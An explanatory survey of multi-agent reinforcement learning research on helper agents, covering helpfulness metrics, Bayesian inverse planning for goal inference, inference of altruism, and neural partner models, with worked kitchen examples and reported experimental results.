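# How agents learn to help other agents: inferring goals and deciding when to assist in multi-agent reinforcement learning

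## What it means for one agent to help another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment. They may compete, share a task, or pursue separate goals. One agent (the helper) may also help another (the recipient) by acting so that the recipient reaches its goal more easily. The recipient can be a person or another program. It usually does not announce its goal, so the helper has to infer the goal from the recipient's behaviour. Researchers study such helpers in small gridworlds, video games and simulated homes, often with household robots or software assistants in mind.

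### Agents, policies and Markov games

An agent's policy is a rule for acting that gives each available action a probability, based on what the agent has observed. In recent systems the policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts.

The classic model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, where the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state of the environment and the action the agent takes. Any other agent in such a model is part of the scenery, with fixed behaviour. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found this too narrow and turned to Markov games, which have room for several agents that all adapt. (Littman's own test case was a two-player game with exactly opposed goals, about as far from helping as one can get.)

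A Markov game has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions. At every step all the agents act, chance picks the next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and on everyone's actions, and each agent gets its own reward. The game is partially observable if the agents see only part of the state. In the notation of *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), agent i looks for a policy that maximises its expected return:

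R_i = E[ Σ_t γ^t · r_i(a_t, s_t) ]

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t the actions of all the agents, r_i the reward of agent i, and γ a discount factor, normally a little below 1, that makes later rewards count less.

When one agent helps another, the main hidden part of the state is the recipient's goal. In the simulated homes used to test household helpers in *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), both agents can see every object, but the helper does not know the recipient's goal. Learning is also harder than with one agent, because each agent's environment includes the other agents' policies and so seems to change whenever they learn (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A recipient behaves differently once it is used to a helper, and a helper trained on the old behaviour may misread the new behaviour.

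### Help as a comparison

Suppose that someone bakes a blueberry pie in nine steps alone, and in six when a robot preheats the oven and fetches things in the meantime. The robot has saved three steps. Freedman and Williams (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, from whom the example comes, build their definition on this subtraction. Helpfulness is the cost of the task when the recipient works alone, minus its cost in the joint plan that both agents carry out:

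H = cost(alone) − cost(joint) = 9 − 6 = 3

Cost can mean steps, seconds, effort or miles driven. The reduction in cost is zero if a robot stands idle or boils water nobody needs, though the same pot of water would help someone making spaghetti. The reduction is negative if the robot drops the flour, and it can be infinite if the recipient could never have finished alone.

Three saved steps mean more in a short task than in a long one, and some tasks leave little room for help at all. The normalised form of helpfulness therefore divides H by the most help that was possible:

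H_N = [cost(alone) − cost(joint)] / [cost(alone) − cost(best joint plan)]

If six steps is the best the pair could have managed, the robot scores 1. A slower robot that only cut the total to eight would score 1/3. Dividing H by the number of steps needed when working alone gives relative helpfulness, which is 3/9, or 1/3, for the first robot.

Studies of household helpers often report speedup instead, which Puig and colleagues define as the time the recipient takes alone divided by the time with the helper, minus one. For the pie, speedup is 9/6 − 1 = 0.5, meaning that working alone takes 50% longer than working with the helper. A speedup of 1 means that the helper halved the time. In the 2023 experiments, a helper that was given the true goal averaged a speedup of 1.29, a rough ceiling for helpers that had to infer the goal. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reports speedup,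 for language models that assist in gridworlds and homes.

The different forms of helpfulness measure different things. Freedman and Williams computed the best plans for making a pie in a simplified simulated kitchen, where the recipient alone needed 10 steps if the shelves were tidy and 16 if they were cluttered. A robot partner reduced these to 6 and 8. Normalised helpfulness was 1 in both kitchens because no pair could have done better, while relative helpfulness rose from 0.4 to 0.5 because clutter gave the robot more to do. In a further run, the robot only watched for the first two steps, until it had recognised the pie, and the pair still finished in six. Waiting therefore added no steps, but this was shown only for this kitchen and its two simulated cooks.

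All of this leaves open whose effort to count. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) counts the recipient's. A joint plan is assistance only if it takes the recipient less effort than her own best plan, and time spent waiting for the robot counts as effort. The recipient must also be able to notice the help. In the paper's example, a rescue worker has to find a medkit on a floor with many rooms. If a robot moves the medkit to room E without her knowing, it saves her nothing if she keeps searching room by room, so the robot first shows her what is in its wagon.

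Freedman and Williams point out an odd consequence of counting only the recipient's effort. When either agent could do the job, the perfect helper does all of it and the recipient need not do anything. They suggest penalizing idle steps, but concede that this suits time better than energy, since an agent that does nothing would still be penalized.

Cost is only one part of the recipient's interests. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) compares the whole course of events with and without the robot, and takes the change in value minus the change in cost. A robot can then be useful by reducing the cost of a task, getting something done that the person would have left undone, or freeing time for something else the person values. In Markov game terms, help is the recipient's expected return with the helper minus its expected return without the helper.

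Such a comparison is counterfactual because it needs two courses of events, and only one takes place. In a simulation, a researcher can run both. An easier method is to replay a recording of a person at home alone and check how well the robot's actions match what the person did next. Patel and Chernova tested two published methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, both ways. On recordings, the methods had F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677, where 1 is a perfect match. In a simulated home, where a resident played by a language model could accept, undo or redirect whatever the robot did, the scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002.

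STREAK increased this resident's workload by a net 160 percent, because the resident had to put back the objects that STREAK misplaced. Patel and Chernova's own method saved 17.7 percent of the workload, and an all-knowing helper saved 44.4 percent. STREAK's figure depends heavily on how the resident reacts. With a scripted resident who did not respond to the robot, STREAK saved a net 20.3 percent, though it disturbed nearly half of all the actions in the resident's normal routine. Nobody has yet checked either resident against real households. However, the drop from the recordings appears with both residents, so a good match with what people do alone is weak evidence that a robot helps them.

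### Intending to help, making a difference, sharing a reward

A small child who tries to help with the shopping may well make it take longer. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, use this case to distinguish the intention to help from the difference the child actually makes, and then test how people weigh the two.

Their participants watched short animations on a grid. A red agent tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue agent can move a box, once, either out of red's way or into it. Wu and colleagues model a judgement about blue in two parts. The first is intention: which aim, helping or hindering, would make blue's moves sensible? (This is inverse planning, a form of Bayesian inference.) The second is a simulation in which blue does not exist. The model runs red's policy a thousand times without blue, with some randomness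 in red's choices, and records how often the outcome would have been different. A weighted sum of the two parts then predicts how responsible people hold blue for red's success or failure:

Responsibility = α + β₁ · Intention + β₂ · Counterfactual

In the first experiment, 200 people saw 30 such scenes. They were split into four equal groups, which rated either what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded without blue, how much effort blue made, or how responsible blue was. In the second, with 150 people and 24 scenes, the agents reasoned about each other. Red could wait for help it expected, and blue could exploit this by picking up a box as if to clear the path and then leaving it where it was. Wu and colleagues fitted several versions of the formula to the responsibility ratings, using the other groups' average ratings as inputs. The table gives each version's correlation with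 people's average judgements.

| Version of the model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and counterfactual | 0.74 | not tested |
| Visible features (outcome, number of moves) | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The combined version fit best both times. In the simple scenes, intention had more weight than the counterfactual (0.69 against 0.25), and adding the counterfactual improved the fit only a little. Once the agents could anticipate and deceive each other, the counterfactual had more weight (0.55 against 0.38). The combined version best described 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the first experiment but only 14 of the 50 in the second, where most people seem to have relied on one consideration or the other.

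A third experiment, with 100 people, examined the recipient's responsibility. Red and blue met twice, and blue behaved the same way both times. Red failed in the second round, either because it ignored help that had worked before or because it fell for the same obstruction again. People who had seen both rounds gave red 72.7 points of responsibility out of 100 and blue 49.9, while people who had seen only the second gave red 44.0 and blue 59.5. To predict red's responsibility, the model keeps blue in the imagined alternative and gives red the belief about blue that red should have formed. These predictions were less accurate than those for blue (a correlation of 0.79, against 0.98). It remains unexplained why people who watched blue obstruct red twice were more divided about blue's intentions than people who watched once.

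These experiments support the distinction between intending to help and making a difference more firmly than they support any definition of "help", because participants rated how responsible blue was and were not asked whether blue had helped. The simulation also checks only whether red reaches the star, whereas most helpers in this field change how soon the recipient gets there. Wu and colleagues mention a scene in which blue altered red's route without altering the result. The practical lesson for engineers is that a program can infer a goal correctly, act to advance it, and still leave the recipient worse off. Detecting this requires comparing the result with what the recipient would have achieved alone.

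Sharing a reward is different from helping. Agents on a team often all receive the same reward when the team succeeds, which gives each of them a stake in the others' success but does not show that any given agent contributed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of language models on mathematics problems, with a Thinker that writes out some reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. Under a shared reward, a Thinker whose notes are useless still receives the full reward whenever the Solver gets the answer right, and in some pairs the Solver did better alone. The paper therefore rewards the Thinker with the joint result minus the result the Solver gets without it, which is the same subtraction used for helpfulness.

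In their main comparison, this raised accuracy on the MATH500 test by between 1 and 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models they tried. It also took extra computation and sometimes lowered scores elsewhere. On a set of competition problems, one model dropped from 57.5 to 45 percent. A better estimate of who contributed is therefore not always a better training signal. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) instead trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents on one collective reward, without estimating what each had added. The average score on 16 benchmarks held out of training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent, and the agents offered one another more help as training went on. A shared reward can evidently lead agents to help one another, but counting offers doesn't measure how much they saved the agents who received them.

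### A kitchen with two possible goals

In Puig and colleagues' simulated homes, the household tasks of setting the table and loading the dishwasher call for many of the same objects. Suppose a recipient stands in a kitchen where plates, forks and glasses lie on the counter, and is equally likely to do either task. The helper doesn't know which task the recipient will do and can't see whether the plates are clean. The recipient picks up a plate, which fits either goal equally well. Its next few steps, towards the table at one end of the room or the dishwasher at the other, are better evidence of its goal.

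Suppose either job takes the recipient 12 steps alone. With help, it takes 8 steps if the helper carries things to the right place, and 18 if it carries them to the wrong place, because the recipient has to fetch them back. Correct help then has a helpfulness of 4 steps and a speedup of 0.5, while mistaken help has a helpfulness of −6 steps and a speedup of about −0.33.

A helper that guesses at random as soon as the recipient lifts the first plate will be right half the time. On average, it adds one step to the recipient's task, yet its average speedup is slightly positive, at about 0.08. This happens because speedup has no upper limit but cannot fall below −1, so bad failures count for less in the average speedup than in the average number of steps. A helper can therefore have a positive average speedup while wasting the recipient's time, and when a study reports only that average, it is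 worth finding out how much the failures delayed the recipient.

To do better than guessing, a helper needs goal inference, which turns the recipient's movements into probabilities for the table and the dishwasher. These probabilities are the helper's belief. The helper then needs to choose an action that suits this belief. If the table and the dishwasher are still equally likely, handing the recipient another plate may be useful in both cases, while carrying one across the room risks taking it to the wrong place. The helper must also decide whether to step in at all, weighing the expected benefit against the risk of getting in the way. Timing affects this decision because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, a late inference leaves little to help with, and an early wrong one can do considerable harm. Finally, the helper needs a training signal, the reward from which it learns its policy. This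 might be the recipient's own reward, a reward for the pair, or a quantity that doesn't involve goals, and the choice determines whether the helper learns to carry plates for someone else at all.

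## Inferring a goal from observed actions

Inverse planning is the usual way to turn a recipient's movements into probabilities over its possible goals. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and works out what to do. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed it as an account of how people understand one another. Wu and colleagues used it to model judgements of intention, and builders of helpers have also adopted it.

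### The calculation

The helper begins with a list of goals the recipient might have and a prior, the probability of each goal before any evidence. The prior can be equal for all goals or favour some. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for instance, gives lower probability to goals that take more effort to reach. For each goal, the helper then plans to work out how good each available action would be for a recipient with that goal. Q_g(s, a) is the return the recipient can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues goal g as well as it can. If each step has a reward of −1, Q_g is minus the number of steps needed to reach g.

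People do not always take the best action, so the helper also needs a model of their mistakes. Most researchers use Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more probable but none is impossible:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β · Q_g(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions available in s. The parameter β is how rational the helper takes the recipient to be. At β = 0 every action is equally likely and behaviour says nothing about goals. As β grows, the probability gathers on the best action, or spreads evenly over several if they tie. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the probability of each observed action:

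P(g | a_1, …, a_t) ∝ P(g) · P(a_1 | s_1, g) · … · P(a_t | s_t, g)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the helper rescales the results to add up to 1. It can update its beliefs after each action by multiplying its current belief in each goal by the probability of that action given that goal, then rescaling.

In the kitchen with the plates, the prior is 0.5 for "set table" and 0.5 for "load dishwasher", and lifting the first plate leaves it there. The recipient then walks towards a cupboard at the table's end of the room, away from the dishwasher. A step in the wrong direction wastes two steps, because the recipient has to undo it, so the two directions differ in value by 2. With β = 0.5, a step towards the cupboard has probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 under "set table" and 0.269 under "load dishwasher". After one step the belief in "set table" is

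(0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.731

A second step raises it to 0.881 and a third to 0.953. Each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.72, so one step back cancels one step forward. A helper with a prior of only 0.2 for "set table", perhaps because dinner is over, would reach 0.834 after the same three steps. The choice of β matters at least as much:

| β | After one step | After two | After three |
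|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.599 | 0.646 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people reason this way. In the study, 16 people watched clips of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings depended partly on routes the dot had not taken. If the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, people thought a goal less likely when the shortest route to it led through the gap. Predictions from the best version of inverse planning correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings.

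However, a crude rule that used only the last move reached 0.96. The difference came mainly from clips in which the latest moves fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favored one. In those clips, people used the whole path, as inverse planning does. A helper probably gains little from the full calculation when a recipient walks straight to its goal, and more when the recent steps are ambiguous.

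### Goals that concern other agents

A laid table is a state of the world, but an agent's goal can also refer to somebody else's goal. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, modelled an observer who watches two agents in a maze and has to decide whether the larger one is helping the smaller one, hindering it, or minding its own business. They gave a Large agent with a social goal this reward:

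R_Large = ρ · E[R_Small] − cost of Large's action

If ρ is positive, Large gains when Small does well, and so it helps. If ρ is negative, it hinders. The size of ρ is how much Large cares about Small relative to its own effort. The expectation E[R_Small] comes from Large's prediction of what Small will do, so the observer has to plan for Small first, then plan for Large in the light of Small's plan, and only then apply Bayes' rule. Ullman and colleagues stopped at one level of this: Small does not reason about Large's goals. (Social MDPs, a later framework, allow deeper nesting.)

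Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios, each shown in full and cut off at three earlier points, for a total of 96 clips. The maze contained a flower and a tree, and in half the scenarios a boulder that only Large could move. Small's moves failed about 40 percent of the time. After each clip, they chose Large's goal from four options. Ullman and colleagues compared these choices with the predictions of inverse planning (at β = 2) and of a regression on ten visual cues, such as Large's distance from Small. The table gives the correlations with human judgements.

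| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All four | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The cue model could identify the flower and the tree as goals, since moving towards a tree is a good sign of wanting to be there. Helping has no single typical movement, because Large could help by pushing Small, clearing the boulder away or stepping aside. The model often gave helping and hindering about equal probability where people were sure. It also transferred badly. After it was fitted to scenarios without a moving boulder, its predictions correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgements of scenarios that had one. The inverse planning model favoured the same goal as people in 23 of the 24 scenarios after the full videos, although Ullman and colleagues had chosen the ranges of its reward parameters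 to suit the clips.

The model's inferences differed from people's judgments earlier in the videos. In one scenario, Small is already close to the flower when Large pushes Small one step closer and then goes to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence that Large was helping. In the model it was not, because Small hardly needed the push and Large could have saved itself the effort. The model also gives Large no reason to help unless Small has some chance of success, whereas people often help even when there is no chance.

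In these mazes, each agent's physical abilities were fixed and known. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats these abilities as unknown. Its agents push and carry objects in a simulated physical world, and an agent that fails to move a ball may be too weak rather than uninterested. The paper's model, SIMPLE, therefore infers goals, relationships and strengths together. It simulates each hypothesis and compares the simulated paths with the observed ones. On 100 test videos with 36 possible goals, people named the right goal 78 percent of the time and the right relationship (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89 percent of the time.

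SIMPLE came closest to human performance overall but had trouble when both agents wanted the same object in different places. In those cases, it identified 59 percent of the goals correctly, compared with 76 percent for people, and often misclassified competition over the object as deliberate obstruction. A household helper could make the same mistake about someone who pulls a plate away only because they want it somewhere else.

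### Private preferences and concern for others

Ullman and colleagues gave their observer four separate explanations to choose from. Most agents have preferences of their own and some concern for others at the same time. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to recover both from behaviour. In their model, agent i acts on

R_i = r_i + λ_i · (average of the other agents' r)

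where r_i is the agent's private reward and λ_i the weight it gives to others. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative λ gains from their losses.

Suppose that Ana lays the table whenever she is at home with Ben, who likes a laid table. She may like it too, or she may do it for him. Her effective reward is r_Ana + λ · r_Ben, where λ is the weight she gives to Ben's reward. If λ is raised by δ and r_Ana is lowered in every state by δ times the reward Ben can expect there, the total stays the same. Ana would act the same way in both cases, so watching her with Ben for longer cannot show which is true. Even if λ is known, her goal is still ambiguous, because a preference for the finished table can lead to the same behaviour as a suitable set of small rewards along the way.

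Observing an agent with different partners can show whether it acts for its own reward or for someone else's. If Ana still lays the table when she is with Cem, who does not care about tables, she probably likes it herself. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. Suppose that, in a game for n players, n + 1 agents are each observed in two groups whose other members behave differently enough. The agents' behaviour then determines the weights λ exactly and the private rewards up to a constant. Three groups can be enough. The proof requires that the agents are in a Boltzmann-type equilibrium and that the observer knows their policies exactly, so it shows what behaviour could reveal in principle.

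The method estimates each group's policies from recordings, then scores every combination of private rewards and weights by how close to rational those policies would be under it. In tests on random three-player games with 512 states, with errors scaled so that a random guess scores 1, the error in λ was 0.024 when the recordings came from four groups and 0.352 when the same number came from one. A second method, which computes the equilibrium directly, had an error of 0.059 with a single group, so one group can sometimes give a good estimate. However, that method was less accurate in four-player games and required too much computation to run in a larger test.

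The larger test was a simulated restaurant kitchen with three chefs, two on each shift, all selfish or slightly spiteful. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' private rewards and then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose λ they could set. With recordings of all three pairs, the partner was nearly as good for the remaining chef as one that knew the true rewards (an error of 0.025, against 0.330 with recordings of one pair). An existing method, MAMQL, learned from one pair and did worse. Raising its partner's λ did not make the chef better off, and sometimes made the chef worse off. This could happen if the method mistook a chef's spite for a preference, because a more altruistic partner would then act on that spite.

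These chefs were simulated to behave as the model assumes. They knew one another's preferences and gave everyone equal weight, whereas a parent would favor their child over a stranger. A household helper may also see the person it helps with the same people every day.

### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the listed goals. Suppose the recipient in the kitchen is packing a picnic, which is not a listed goal, and the basket is next to the cupboard. Three steps in that direction still raise the helper's belief in "set table" to 0.953, and it starts laying the table. Tracking uncertainty does not prevent this mistake because, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, such a helper considers which listed goal is right but not whether any of them is. In their example, a woman pushes a robot arm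 because she wants it to stay further away from her. If no listed goal includes that wish, the robot learns something she did not intend.

One remedy is to estimate β along with the goal. If β is low under every listed goal, meaning the recipient's actions look nearly random, the list may be incomplete, and the helper should draw weaker conclusions. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops this idea and notes that a low β can also mean that the model of the person's errors is wrong, and that a long, flexible list may always contain some goal that fits. The check also fails in the picnic example, because the steps fit "set table" well until the recipient puts a plate in the basket.

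The maze experiments measured the effect of considering too few possibilities. When Baker and colleagues allowed only one fixed goal per clip, their model could explain every detour only as noise. It fitted people's ratings best at β = 0.5, with a correlation of 0.82. Letting the goal change during the clip raised the best β to 2 and the correlation to 0.97. In a second experiment, people judged in hindsight what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlation was 0.57 with a fixed goal and 0.95 when the goal could change.

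### Errors that follow a pattern

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random and more likely when they lose little reward, but many real mistakes are not random. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who looks no more than four steps ahead, takes a nearby reward and never sees a much better one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the person finds the two rewards about equally good. In simulations, using a wrong model of the errors harmed the inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue more strongly that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover an unknown reward.

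The effect of a wrong human model depends on the size of the error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that under several simulated biases, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In the kitchen example, a large error would be to assume a β of 0.5 when the recipient's is really 0.1. After three steps, the helper would be 95 percent sure when it should be 65 percent sure, and it would be wrong in more than a third of such cases.

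With a more realistic model of planning, an observer can use some of an agent's mistakes as evidence of its goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that plan a little, act, and plan again, so they can run into dead ends and turn back. An observer with this model can infer the goal even from a failed attempt. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) goes further and models mistaken goals, mistaken plans and errors in execution separately.

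The observer can also be wrong about what an action costs. Two colleagues who share a burrito may go and fetch a knife, which looks wasteful if effort is the only cost. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add a cost of discomfort:

discomfort = risk · (1 − I)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, I is how intimate they are, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. For a couple, biting from the same burrito causes little discomfort, and using the knife would be odd. In six experiments with 1,554 people, the model captured the inferences readers of short stories made about desires, surroundings and relationships. A helper that lacks the discomfort term could mistake awkwardness for a preference.

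### The cost of planning for every goal

Exact inverse planning has to compute a plan for every candidate goal. If the recipient might want any combination of 20 objects on the table, there are over a million candidates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduce the computation by tracking a limited sample of hypotheses and extending each plan only as new actions are observed.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) replaces the fixed list of goals with a model that proposes a few goals based on the observed actions, then checks them with Bayes' rule. In a game where an agent spells words with lettered blocks, an "i" on top of an "n" suggests "pink", so the model doesn't have to plan for most other words. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that share control with a person, and considers several proposed goals at once instead of committing to one. Zhang and colleagues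 instead train a language model to propose the goals. These methods require less planning, but a goal that is never proposed gets probability zero, as does a goal missing from a fixed list.

### A recipient who expects help

The calculation so far applies to a recipient that acts as it would alone. Once a helper is carrying plates to the table, the recipient may instead fetch napkins from a drawer beside the dishwasher. Three steps in that direction lower the belief in "set table" from 0.953 back to 0.5, although the recipient's goal has not changed.

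A recipient may also act to make its goal understood. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies this in an assistance game, where both agents share a reward that depends on a goal only the recipient knows. For example, the pair has stacked two blocks, and each agent will add one more, starting with the recipient. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

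Take a helper that reads the recipient as someone building alone, and call its prior for the first shape b. A block at the side is the only good move for the first shape and one of two good moves for the second. Even if the helper assumes perfect rationality, its belief in the first shape after seeing that move is only

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2 this comes to 0.33, so the helper puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the recipient starts with a block on top instead, the first shape can no longer be built. Whenever b is below one third, a recipient who wants the first shape has no move that leads to it.

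Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this with a helper that expects the recipient to take the helper's reaction into account. A recipient who wants the second shape does better to place the first block on top, because the helper will then certainly add the side block. Placing the first block at the side therefore signals the first shape, and the helper's belief in that shape approaches 1 as the recipient's assumed rationality grows. This works in one step only in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

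The remedy can make the helper less successful if the recipient is not signalling. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that mistaking a non-signalling recipient for a signalling one is always worse than the reverse mistake. In the block game, a non-signalling recipient who wants the second shape starts at the side half the time, and the new helper then builds the wrong shape. With b = 0.2, the new helper succeeds in 60 percent of games with such recipients, while the plain helper succeeds in 80 percent. With signalling recipients, the new helper always succeeds and the plain one still succeeds in 80 percent of games, so the two do equally well overall if half of all recipients signal.

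Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that their helper gives the recipient more control even if its model of the recipient is inaccurate, because the recipient can now get any of the shapes by making the right first move. The recipient still has to discover that move, and they tested the method only in calculations, not with human builders.

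## Neural networks that infer goals and abilities

A helper that uses inverse planning has to plan for every candidate goal while the recipient acts. A neural network can do most of this work in advance by learning from many recordings of behaviour to make predictions about the agents in them. Once trained, it turns new observations into a prediction in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference because the computation used in training is spread over all later predictions.

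### Predicting what a partner will do

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, an early network of this kind that predicts an agent's behaviour without being given the agent's goals. It has three parts. A character net turns recordings of the agent's past episodes into an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises the agent's distinctive traits. A mental state net does the same for the current episode so far. A prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state to predict the agent's next action, among other things.

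In gridworlds where each agent strongly preferred one of four objects, an embedding of two numbers was enough to identify that object, even when the network was trained only to predict the agent's next action. Two numbers were too few for a more varied set of agents, and Rabinowitz and colleagues could find little structure in a larger embedding until they limited how much information it could carry. A network can therefore predict an agent well while encoding the agent's goal in a form that a designer cannot read.

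ToMnet observed the whole grid, but a helper often sees less than that. LIAM, a method from Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needs the partner's observations and actions only during training. An encoder reads the helper's own observations and past actions and produces an embedding z_t. From this, a decoder tries to reconstruct what the partner saw and did at the same moment. Training minimises the loss

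L = (1/H) · Σ_t [ (f_o(z_t) − o_t)² − log f_π(a_t | z_t) ]

Here o_t and a_t are the partner's observation and action at step t, f_o and f_π are the decoder's reconstructions of them, and H is the number of steps. The squared difference penalises mistakes about what the partner saw, and the logarithm penalises giving a low probability to what it did. After training, the decoder is not needed, and the helper's policy receives z_t as an extra input. In three test environments, LIAM's returns were closer to those of a version that could always see the partner's observations and actions than to those of a network with no partner model.

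A summary learned in this way may still lack the information a helper needs. In the earlier kitchen example, a network can correctly predict that the recipient will pick up a plate without distinguishing "set table" from "load dishwasher". Training on the next action does little to separate two goals until they lead to different actions, and by then the helper has already lost time. The problem is worse if the partner's actions do not affect anything the helper observes. Papoudakis and colleagues note that the embedding is then just an average over all possible partners.

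Predicting something other than actions does not solve the problem everywhere. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate encoders to predict the other agent's actions, its observations, future states and the learner's own future rewards. Each of the four did poorly in at least one of four games. In simplified poker, where a hand lasts two or three steps, LIAM was among the best methods. In a predator–prey game it struggled, and an existing method based on future states sometimes did worse than having no model of the other agents. (Most of these games are competitive, so they test the summaries more than they test helping.)

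Language models show a related gap. In the simulated collaborations of *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), sharing information made it much easier for models to predict what kind of action their partners would take, but not which object or room the action would involve. A helper might therefore expect its partner to fetch something without knowing what. Models that were better at the task were not reliably better at predicting their partners.

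The benefit of a learned summary also depends on how clearly the helper can already see its partner's goal. In a foraging game in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the summary raised the average return by 5.5 percent when the goal was almost visible and by 95.2 percent when the helper's information about it was very noisy.

### Rewarding goals that explain the actions

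A helper can plan more directly with a list of named goals than with an embedding. MindZero, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains a small language model to write such a list. The model receives the recipient's actions so far and proposes N goals g_1, …, g_N with probabilities q_1, …, q_N that add up to 1. Its reward is

R = Σ_i q_i · [ log P(a_1, …, a_t | g_i) + log P(g_i) ] − Σ_i q_i · log q_i

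The likelihood P(a_1, …, a_t | g_i) is how probable the observed actions would be if g_i were the recipient's goal, and P(g_i) is the goal's prior. Both are weighted by the probability that the model assigns to the goal. The last sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of these probabilities. It is zero if one goal has all the probability and highest if all the goals are equally likely, so it rewards spreading probability across goals.

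This example reuses the recipient's first step towards the cupboard, which has a probability of 0.731 under "set table" and 0.269 under "load dishwasher". The two goals have equal priors. The table gives the reward for three answers that list both goals.

| Probability of "set table" | Likelihood and prior | Spread | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.006 | 0 | −1.006 |
| 0.731 | −1.275 | 0.582 | −0.693 |
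| 0.5 | −1.506 | 0.693 | −0.813 |

The best answer is 0.731, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. For any fixed list of different goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule within the list. The model can then improve only by listing goals that are more plausible or explain the actions better. Without the spread term, the best answer would put all the probability on "set table" after a single step.

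The formula assumes that the listed goals are all different. If the model wrote "set table" twice, with probability 0.5 each time, it would score −0.313, better than any answer in the table. An implementation therefore has to merge or reject duplicates.

Training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to the same situation (32 here) and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The recordings don't need to be labeled with the recipient's true goal, but training does need a source of likelihoods and priors. In a gridworld, Zhang and colleagues used a planner for the likelihoods and gave every goal the same prior. In simulated homes, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, estimated both. The planning for each goal now takes place during training instead of while someone is waiting for help.

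### Speedups in a gridworld and a simulated home

The gridworld has eight objects, and the recipient's goal is to put two of them next to each other. At each step, the trained model outputs two possible pairs, and the helper chooses its moves by their average value across both pairs, weighted by each pair's probability. In the home test, Online Watch-And-Help, the recipient does chores such as setting the table or loading the fridge, and the model outputs a list of ten possible goals. Puig and colleagues created both this test and the planner that acts on the list. The recipients in both settings were programs.

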